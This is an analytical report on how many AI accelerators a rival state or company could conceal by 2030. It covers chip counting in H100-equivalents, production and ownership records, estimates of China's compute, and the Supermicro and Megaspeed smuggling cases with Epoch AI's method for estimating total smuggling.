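# How many AI accelerators a rival could hide, and whether they would matter by 2030

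## What it means to hide AI chips, and how they are counted

AI accelerators, also called AI chips, are processors specialised for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Prominent examples are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and researchers have proposed treaties under which inspectors would register and monitor the chips. Both policies raise the question of how many accelerators a state or company could hold without its rivals knowing, and whether that many could change the balance of AI capability by 2030.

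### Why chips are the thing to count

Training a model takes data, skilled people, software and computing power, or compute. Data and software are easy to copy and hard to track, but compute comes from physical chips that somebody has to buy, ship, house and supply with electricity. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, cost about $34,000 at its release, and a current chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases on AI hardware and models. Epoch AI also finds that chips and the computing time to run them take up 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies for which it has a breakdown.

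Very few firms can make AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading-edge ones, three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of their high-bandwidth memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, which accounted for roughly 6% of AI chips in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that nobody can run a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex, and they expect this to hold for some years. If they are right, any chips hidden in the near future will have come from known factories.

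This is one reason why Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that inspectors track chips rather than search for secret data centres. They add that a covert site may be hard to find, and that developers are learning to train one model across many sites, so no single building has to stand out. Inspectors would first establish where every chip is at some starting date, then keep monitoring it. A hidden stock consists of the chips they miss in the first step or lose track of in the second.

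Compute is a main driver of AI capability, though not the only one. Algorithms also become more efficient, so a fixed number of chips can support more capable AI each year.

### Untraced, smuggled and hidden

Three groups of chips are easy to confuse, and a chip can belong to any one of them without belonging to the others.

Untraced chips are chips that are known to exist but have no named owner in public records. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten start with 20.2 million chips worldwide and trace 15.7 million of them to specific companies. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, a mix of smaller known companies and unknowns. Untraced chips are not necessarily smuggled or hidden. For example, if a regional cloud company lawfully bought 2,000 GPUs and advertises them for rent, its chips may well be among the 3.36 million,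 because nobody compiling a world database has covered firms that small.

Smuggled chips are chips moved into a country in breach of export controls. In its work on smuggling, Epoch AI counts only chips that physically enter China, not the computing time that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres, which US rules generally permit. Smuggled chips may be held or sold openly once they arrive. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, many with photographs. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and other data to identify routes by which restricted Nvidia chips likely reach universities and research institutions. A smuggled chip has a named holder if government records list it under the university that acquired it.

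A hidden stock consists of chips whose existence or holder is unknown to a rival's intelligence service or an inspector. A published case would no longer be secret, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a large cloud company lawfully buys 50,000 chips, which public databases attribute to it, and then secretly transfers them to a military laboratory. The chips are neither smuggled nor untraced, but a rival who believes they serve the company's customers is wrong about who holds them. The databases could easily miss the transfer because their ownership figures are inferred largely from company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates.

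The number of hidden chips could be higher or lower than the number of untraced chips. Most untraced chips may be visible to anyone who looks, while some chips may not be with their recorded owner. Adding smuggled chips to untraced ones does not give the hidden total either, because a chip can be in both groups and be counted twice.

Uncertainty in the estimates is a further source of confusion. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 Ascend chips, whereas *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) gives about 800,000. The lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, without imported parts, so the gap of 600,000 does not necessarily consist of hidden chips. Epoch AI (2026) assigns all Ascends to Chinese customers collectively, without a breakdown by customer. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat the data on Chinese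 computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is generally opaque. These estimates all rely on open sources, and an intelligence service may know a good deal more. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count the country's chips by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, includes the hope that the US government secretly keeps a credible estimate of its own.

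Even when no chips are hidden, a rival may know the building, the owner and the number of chips but not what they are computing. Knowing who owns the chips helps little. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, get almost all their compute from cloud companies, and Epoch AI tracks use separately from ownership (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). Scher and Thiergart describe a check they call compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its work, inspectors re-run a sample of the entries on machines that both sides trust, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

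They consider this difficult, since machines that both sides trust are hard to find and a determined state would try to fool the other tests. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic, mainly because they would let inspectors who remain in doubt cut the power to the whole facility as a last resort. That would stop a violation, but also all the permitted work. The difference between secretly using known chips and hiding chips matters for estimates of size, because the first is limited by the visible stock and the second by the owner's ability to conceal it.

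### The rivals, and the two situations

The rivals are the United States, China and the companies that own most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese customers owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and compute rented abroad. ChinaTalk includes both and puts China's share at about an eighth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarises a count based on customs records and domestic production, which gives about 10% for China and 72% for the United States since 2022. These estimates differ partly because they include different things, so a claim that China has more compute than expected may not involve any concealment.

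In an open race, where nobody's AI development is limited, a state's hidden chips add to its visible ones. They matter only if the hidden stock is large compared with the leader's visible stock, and that comparison gets worse for the hider every year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Hidden chips also become outdated. Among leading designs since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, so chips that are new in 2026 would be near the end of their usual period of frontier use in 2030. A state in an open race may still want to conceal how it obtained its chips or how strong it has become, but hiding them gives it no extra computing power.

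The comparison changes if the United States and China agree to cap the size of training runs and put their declared chips under inspection. A state that hid some of its chips could then run a covert project, developing AI on those chips while claiming to comply. The hidden chips would compete with whatever the cap still permits, which might be very little. Scher and Thiergart expect a well-resourced violator to spread a forbidden run over many sites, and they conclude that even fairly small groups of chips, such as 5,000, may need monitoring.

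Koopmanschap and Barten divide the inspectors' work under the agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody declared. If the second task succeeds, the hidden stock can never exceed what the cheating state held back on the day the agreement began. They expect the third task to become unworkable first. As algorithms improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips, so the facility can be smaller and harder to tell apart from other buildings, and inspectors have more buildings to check.

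### H100-equivalents

AI chips differ too much in speed for a simple count to measure computing power. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. ("Dense" excludes the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros.) Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e.

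The same H100e total can represent widely different numbers of physical objects. The ratios below come from Epoch AI, You and colleagues, and ChinaTalk, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Chip | H100e per chip | Chips in a stock of 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | about 2.5 | 40,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | about 2.3 | 43,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 0.77 | 130,000 |
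| Amazon Trainium2 | about 0.67 | 150,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | about 0.15 | 670,000 |

A state hiding B200s would thus need to conceal less than a third as many chips as one hiding the same total nominal computing power in Ascend 910Cs.

H100e measures nominal power because it is a ratio of specifications on paper. It leaves out memory, networking and software, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. Leaving out memory can matter a lot, as with the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to satisfy the export rules of the time. The H20 scores 0.15 in the table because its arithmetic is slow, but its memory bandwidth is high, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference, the running of a finished model. The low score is a fairer guide to the chip's usefulness for training.

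The rated speed of Huawei's chips may not reflect their speed in practice. Huawei has also published no 8-bit figure for the 910C, so You and colleagues assume that it is twice the 16-bit figure. Epoch AI has since built an index for inference that includes memory and communication between chips. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Counting in H100e can therefore understate the capacity of a stock of recent chips to run trained models.

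### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP:

**training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real run achieves. It is always below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another, and some fail.

The specifications that You and colleagues list imply that one H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or half that, just under 10¹⁵, with more precise 16-bit numbers. If 100,000 H100s ran for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision. This is roughly two-thirds of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run as of mid-2026, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

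The 40% figure is an assumption. At 30%, the same chips would deliver 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and at 50%, 4.3 × 10²⁶. Running fewer chips for longer can make up for the smaller number, but only to a limited extent. The 5,000 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to do as much computation as 100,000 chips do in 100 days. A project that started in late 2026 would finish in 2032.

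Eight-bit arithmetic doubles the chips' peak speed. At the same utilisation, the 100,000 chips would reach 6.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, or the original total in 50. Epoch AI believes that the major laboratories now widely use 8-bit formats for training, so a hidden project might too. Its speed would probably less than double, because some training steps need higher precision and faster arithmetic leaves the chips idle for longer while data moves through memory and the network. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, supports even lower precision, but when IFP, a Washington think tank, analysed chip exports to China, it found no evidence that any developer had used those low-precision features at scale. Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink the formats below the 8 or 4 bits now common.

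## Production and ownership records

The simplest way to estimate the maximum size of a hidden stock of AI chips is to subtract the chips with a known owner from the total that the world's few makers have produced. This estimate assumes that the recorded owners really hold the chips attributed to them.

### Counting what the makers produced

The count is possible because few firms handle an AI chip before it reaches a customer. Production depends on TSMC's factories, the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step that joins the processor and its memory stacks in one module. TSMC also dominates packaging, with a process called CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield. Inspectors with access to these plants could count nearly all the advanced chips made outside China.

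Nobody has that access today, so public estimates of chip numbers start from financial data. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales combines the company's revenue from AI computing with estimated prices for each type of chip. For Google's TPUs, it uses the accounts of Broadcom, which supplies them. Most of the resulting 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its figures for Nvidia and least confident in those for Amazon.

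Corrections to chip estimates can be large. In March 2026, Amazon's disclosures led Epoch AI to cut its estimate of the number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. At 0.67 H100e per chip, that removed over 700,000 H100e from the world total. Two months earlier, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% but its estimate of their number by only 5%, because it believed Google had moved to newer generations sooner than previously estimated.

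Koopmanschap and Barten's subtraction leaves about 4.5 million of 20.2 million units without a named owner. They expect that more work could trace many of these, "leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", which they use as a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. They give no calculation for the step from 4.5 million to one million, so the ceiling rests partly on their judgement.

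### Chips or H100-equivalents

Koopmanschap and Barten call their units chips, but the numbers are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100e, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China, close to the New York Times figure of 1.16 million H100e for Chinese companies at the end of 2025, as quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. A count of physical chips would be much higher, because Chinese customers legally bought about 1.9 million Nvidia chips between 2020 and 2025, according to ChinaTalk, and that figure excludes Huawei chips.

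The correction hardly affects the paper's argument, because Koopmanschap and Barten also state the size of facilities in H100e. But the number of physical chips equivalent to their million H100e depends on the chip model.

The total is also out of date, because Epoch AI's ownership data end with 2025. In the last quarter of that year, the five makers it covers shipped about 4.5 million H100e, including 2.96 million from Nvidia, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. If shipments have kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the makers added about 22 million H100e in the first nine months of 2026, and the world total was about 42 million at the end of September. One published figure supports this extrapolation. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about twice Google's total for the last quarter of 2025, which matches the growth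 expected from the trend.

### From untraced to hidden in one place

Koopmanschap and Barten's ceiling assumes that chips the public cannot trace could be gathered in one secret cluster, and that assumption deserves a closer look.

Much is known about the 3.36 million H100e with "other" owners, even without a full list. According to Epoch AI, the five largest American owners (hyperscalers) held 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million H100e. Adding 0.55 million for xAI and 0.85 million for CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, gives 15.7 million, so these seven companies appear to make up the whole traced amount. Among the remaining owners, Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller AI cloud companies (neoclouds), firms that buy chips for their own use, and scientific institutions such as the US national laboratories. Tesla alone reported 120,000 H100e in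 2025.

Another large group is projects that governments outside the United States promote but companies mostly own. Nvidia calls them "sovereign AI", and they made up about 15% of its data centre revenue in 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world stock tripled that year, so makers added roughly 13 million H100e. If Nvidia supplied two-thirds of that and sovereign projects took 15% of Nvidia's share, they received about 1.3 million H100e. Nvidia names Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom as the main locations. These projects overlap with the neoclouds, so adding the two groups would count some chips twice, but they show how much of the remainder belongs to owners who advertise their purchases.

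The rest is probably spread over many countries and companies, so a single hider would have to acquire it and bring it together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip owners estimates that Stargate Abilene, a very large site in Texas where OpenAI rents computing power, had about 510,000 H100e and 590 megawatts of power for its computing equipment in March 2026. A cluster of a million H100e at the same efficiency would be about twice that size and need nearly 1.2 gigawatts. A million H100e therefore looks too high as a ceiling for one hidden site.

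It may be too low in another respect, because nobody has checked the chips counted as traced by comparing factory records with installed machines. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's total sales and then divides them among owners by each company's share of revenue, such as 21% for Microsoft and about 13% for Meta in 2025. If Nvidia had sold 10% more chips than estimated, this method would give every owner 10% more, and no discrepancy would appear. For Google and Amazon, Epoch AI assigns every chip of their own design to the company itself. These assumptions are reasonable for studying the industry, but a secret transfer would not show up in the results.

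The uncertainty in a single owner's total can also exceed the ceiling. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a width of 1.4 million. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, of which Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands, and Nvidia's unsold inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025.

Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are either. Koopmanschap and Barten say that Epoch AI has identified facilities housing 15% of the world's chips. That share matches an older count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which found about 2.5 million H100e at 13 American sites out of 15 million worldwide in late 2025. Epoch AI's later analysis *Largest AI Data Center* puts the share at 26%, or 5.2 million H100e, as of March 2026. Most of the remaining chips are presumably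 in ordinary commercial data centres that nobody has catalogued, but public records alone cannot confirm this.

The figure of a million is therefore a fair guess at how much the public could not account for at the end of 2025, but it is a poor guide to what any particular state could hide. That depends more on the state's own access to chips, and there are separate estimates for China.

### How much compute China has

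ChinaTalk's estimate is about 2.8 million H100e and, unlike Epoch AI's estimate of 1.12 million, includes smuggled and rented chips. Two authors reached this figure independently and compared results only after finishing. One added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and rented capacity. The other estimated how much compute China would need to train its models and serve them to users.

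The supply estimate has a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100e. Legal imports are the most certain part of it. They total a little over 460,000 H100e, with an interval of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly all of them came from Nvidia, which repeatedly redesigned its chips to comply with US export rules as they tightened.

| Nvidia chip | Last legal sales to China | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
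| A100 | October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Smuggled chips account for roughly 450,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 in ChinaTalk's median estimates, leaving about 1.9 million for domestic chips and rented capacity together. Epoch AI's China total includes about 700,000 H100e beyond official Nvidia purchases, nearly all of it from Huawei. If ChinaTalk's figure for domestic chips is similar, rented capacity accounts for about 1.2 million H100e, more than any other part of ChinaTalk's total. In that case, the two totals are compatible and differ mostly because they include different categories.

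ChinaTalk's supply and demand estimates agree, but this is weak evidence about hidden chips. ChinaTalk is confident in its number only to within an order of magnitude. The demand estimate covers the needs of the country's models, so it would probably not include a secret project. If the supply count included that project's chips, supply should exceed demand, but an excess of several hundred thousand H100e would not be detectable with an interval 3 million H100e wide.

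Legal imports may soon grow substantially. The US government has licensed exports of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100 and is not downgraded for the Chinese market. Nvidia had shipped none by the end of its fiscal quarter in January 2026, but in April Epoch AI described it as preparing to ship them. ChinaTalk left the pending orders out of its total because they seemed to be in "regulatory limbo".

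The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s sent to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. That is also more than ChinaTalk estimates China has now in total. Legal sales are easy to see in Nvidia's accounts, but the accounts do not show where chips go after the first buyer. A state could therefore build a hidden stock from legal imports, and outsiders would know how many chips it had imported but not where all of them were.

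### Chips made inside China

Domestic production is harder to check because the factory, the buyer and the government that could inspect them are all in one country. Huawei, the largest producer, relies on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and on 5 to 7 nanometre-class processes, which are older than those TSMC uses for the newest Nvidia chips. Voronoi puts Huawei's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 132,000 H100e, equal to about 170,000 Ascend 910Cs and to 4.5% of Nvidia's shipments that quarter.

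The US Commerce Department's figure for the whole year is 600,000 Ascends below the higher published estimate. If all the disputed chips were 910Cs, they would equal about 460,000 H100e. Unless the figures differ only because they use different definitions, an outsider who does not know which is right could miss a stock of several hundred thousand H100e even if nobody had hidden a factory.

Sales records might not reveal hidden chips. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it made and warns that this may be wrong. Chips that Huawei kept, or delivered to a state body without a public contract, would have no ownership record to compare with production. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, publishes the number of units it produced and sold in its annual report, but for Huawei, Epoch AI has to combine outside analysts' estimates.

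High-bandwidth memory offers an indirect check on production, because AI chips need it and China makes little of it. An outsider who knew how much Huawei could obtain could put an upper limit on the number of accelerators it could finish, whatever SMIC's capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that the ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two ratios for 2028 implies that Huawei would produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia.

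Smuggled memory would raise this limit. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times its entire domestic memory supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's.

These comparisons are reassuring about the balance of visible compute, but less so about hidden stocks. If Nvidia's shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will exceed 100 million H100e in 2028. Huawei could fall further behind, to 1% of Nvidia's output, and still produce over a million H100e that year, as many as Chinese companies officially owned at the end of 2025.

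Outsiders can verify where some of the chips end up. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data centre in Inner Mongolia contains 81,000 H100e of Ascend chips and has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment. The estimate combines satellite images and a model of the site's cooling equipment with company disclosures and information about which chips were available. This method works for a site whose owner has talked about it. The site also illustrates a disadvantage of hiding domestic chips, because Horinger needs nearly twice as much power per H100e as Stargate Abilene.

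### Companies, and chips in plain sight

Private companies leave more records than states do, since they raise money from investors and buy from suppliers that also publish accounts. CoreWeave, for example, told US regulators that it had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later. Dividing the added power by the added GPUs gives 1,472 watts each, which fits an H100 or H200 plus its share of the server's power. Epoch AI could therefore infer the type of chip as well as the number.

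It then checked its 2025 estimate against CoreWeave's income. At typical rental prices, with customers using 80% of the capacity, the estimated fleet should have earned about $4.9 billion. CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion. A large set of hidden chips would have cost billions of dollars and earned no income. A small set could go unnoticed, because the calculation has a margin of error of about 6% either way, or some 50,000 H100e of CoreWeave's stock.

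Suppliers can reveal a purchase before the buyer has installed anything. Broadcom has reported $21 billion in TPU orders from Anthropic and said that the deliveries planned for 2026 amount to a gigawatt, which Epoch AI estimates is roughly 600,000 chips. To hide an order that large, both the supplier and the buyer would have to keep it secret and possibly falsify their accounts.

But purchase records do not show who uses the chips, or for what. At Abilene, the property companies Crusoe and Blue Owl own all or part of the site, Oracle buys the computing equipment, and OpenAI uses it. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out again. Epoch AI's median estimates of the compute used by five leading AI developers in December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100e, about 30% of the world stock. The rest served other cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, search, and many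 other uses. Epoch AI says it cannot tell which of the hyperscalers' main uses is the largest.

The uncertainty is greatest for developers inside large companies. Google DeepMind could have used anywhere from 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100e, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Google could have moved several hundred thousand H100e between uses without taking DeepMind outside that range. For OpenAI, which publishes its total power capacity, the range is narrower relative to the estimate, but outsiders know only approximately how it divides its computing between research and serving users.

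A company that wanted to run a secret project would therefore have little reason to hide its chip purchases. It could use chips that everyone knows it owns, giving up whatever they would otherwise have earned. Employees would know, and cloud customers might notice a sudden shortage, but the change would not appear in the company's accounts or its suppliers'.

### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

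China's total is hard to estimate for the same reason: the the company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. When a Chinese firm rents American chips in a foreign data centre, ownership records list them under the cloud company. For example, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is one of Oracle's AI customers, and Oracle reportedly serves its Chinese clients from data centres outside China. US export rules allowed such rentals as of early 2026.

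ChinaTalk says the two biggest reasons for its wide interval are smuggling and the lack of knowledge about remote access. It calls for a "know your customer" rule requiring cloud companies to verify who is renting their machines, and argues that the US government needs this information even if it does not intend to stop the rentals.

Rented chips are a poor basis for a covert project, though they can add a great deal to China's capability in an open race. The cloud company knows where the machines are and which account is using them, even if it does not know who is behind the account, and it can switch the machines off. If the host country joined an agreement to limit training runs, its inspectors could examine the data centre. China would more plausibly hide chips on its own territory, so ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100e overstates the pool it could draw on, perhaps by more than a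 million.

### A constant error in a growing stock

All these figures will grow by 2030. The million unaccounted-for H100e in Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate were about 5% of the world stock at the end of 2025. The table shows how many millions of H100e would be unaccounted for in later years if outsiders still could not account for 5% of the stock. In one case annual shipments keep growing 2.5-fold a year, and in the other growth slows to 1.5-fold from 2027. Neither case subtracts chips that wear out or are retired.

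| End of year | World stock, 2.5-fold growth | 5% of it | World stock, slower growth | 5% of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.0 |
| 2026 | 53 | 2.7 | 53 | 2.7 |
| 2027 | 136 | 6.8 | 112 | 5.6 |
| 2028 | 343 | 17 | 200 | 10 |
| 2029 | 860 | 43 | 331 | 17 |

The faster path may be impossible because it would require a huge expansion of factories and power supply. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is already slowing, though they are not statistically significant. Even on the slower path, the unexplained amount would be 17 times as large at the start of 2030 as at the start of 2026.

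The 5% share could also change. Hyperscalers held 63% of the world stock in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, which made the total easier to trace. But Nvidia said that its other customers led the growth in its data centre sales in the quarter ending January 2026, and outsiders know less about those customers. Inspectors with access to factory records should do much better than researchers who rely on public accounts.

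The number of chips to hide grows more slowly than their total computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). When the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of chips rose by only about 65%, to roughly 800,000, because newer chips are faster. A rival hiding chips in 2030 would need fewer of them for the same nominal computing power.

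In an open race, hiding a constant share of chips gives no growing advantage, because the visible stock grows at the same rate. Under an agreement that caps training runs at a fixed size, the absolute amount hidden matters, and so does the starting date. A first inventory that missed 5% of the world's chips would leave out 2.7 million H100e if held at the end of 2026, and between 10 million and 17 million if held two years later.

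## Smuggling cases and the estimates built on them

Smuggling is the only documented way that large numbers of AI chips have moved without the knowledge of the authorities trying to control them. Prosecutors and journalists later uncovered some of this smuggling, so the cases indicate how many chips can get past a control system and how long detection takes. Almost all the evidence concerns Nvidia chips going to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of the total. It estimates that 660,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world stock, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

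### The two largest cases

Two cases make up about 90% of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling. The larger one involves Supermicro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder, a sales manager and an outside contractor with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, starting around October 2023, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Epoch AI converts this to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming half were B200s. The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026. By then the co-founder had pleaded not guilty and the sales manager was a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

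Prosecutors specify only $510 million worth of servers that reached China, in April and May 2025. But they also say the front company that ordered the servers could not have stored or used so many, and sent most of them on to China. According to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026), one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned in 2024 and 2025 came from this customer. The customer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald (2026) points out in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that the firm's servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

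Anyone who compared those two figures could have seen a problem, but charges came about two and a half years after the alleged scheme began. Officials knew before the public did, because the Commerce Department had put shipments to the firm on hold well before the indictment. When a department officer came to inspect the servers in December 2025, the conspirators allegedly showed dummies in place of machines that were already in China.

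The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Chinese companies, which US rules generally allow. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100e, assuming 80% were B200s.

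Nobody has publicly established whether those chips were missing. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but did not say how many it found in those warehouses. Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. In a November 2026 statement, the US government confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Raj reports in *Explained* that the Commerce Department blacklisted the company a few days later, citing the risk of diversion. If Nvidia is right, the total for the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list falls from about 282,000 H100e to 171,000.

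A newer allegation would raise the total instead. In November 2026 the technology news site The Information reported that companies linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, had moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips to China since 2023. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* puts their value at about $7.5 billion, including the $4.6 billion worth that Megaspeed imported, so the 240,000 seem to include the 86,000 chips that Nvidia located in its audit. Without Megaspeed's imports, the allegation adds about 100,000 chips to those on Epoch AI's list. The Information also says the chips were mostly H100s and H200s. If that is true of Megaspeed's missing 50,000, they amount to only about 50,000 H100e.

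### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI estimates the total in two ways and then combines the results. One estimate is based on diversion, the point at which chips leave the legal supply chain. Epoch AI adds up the alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, reduces the sum because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and increases it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Besides Supermicro and Megaspeed, the list has ten smaller cases, ranging from a Singapore company accused of diverting 10,000 chips to a student who moved six.

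The increase depends on the detection rate, defined here as the share of diverted computing power that eventually appears in a public case. Epoch AI's median estimate of this rate is 25%. Dividing 282,000 H100e by 0.25 gives about 1.1 million, but the median estimate of diversion is about 530,000.

Most of the difference arises because Epoch AI shrinks the 282,000 before dividing. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers went to China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also multiplies the allegations by a general accuracy factor with a median of 80%. Using the midpoint for each of the two large cases, and 30,000 H100e for the small ones, the calculation becomes:

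**(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e**

The remaining gap of about 80,000 probably comes from Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for each uncertain number and calculates a result. The median of such results usually differs from the result calculated from the midpoints alone.

Epoch AI also gives two 90% intervals for the detection rate, 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The medians are nearly equal (25% and 24.5%), so the discrepancy hardly changes the central estimate, but it does affect the low end. In the calculation above, the known cases come to about 153,000 H100e after the corrections, which implies a total of 255,000 if the detection rate is 60% and 191,000 if it is 80%. At 10%, the total would be 1.5 million. Uncertainty about the detection rate therefore accounts for most of the width of the diversion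 estimate, which runs from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled chips. Epoch AI bases its estimate partly on the detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It considers these crimes more like chip smuggling than drug trafficking is, because large chip deals also involve financial fraud. It expects a higher detection rate for chips than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

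The analogy is reasonable, but a single percentage works better for many small cases than for a few huge ones. If investigators had missed only the Supermicro case, the same method would have given less than half the total. The allegation of 240,000 chips appeared about seven months after Epoch AI's estimate, and discoveries like it are to be expected if most smuggling was still unknown in April.

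The other estimate starts with resale inside China, where trading these chips is legal. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, a method it takes from the work behind CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). The evidence on vendors comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times, which a month later found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

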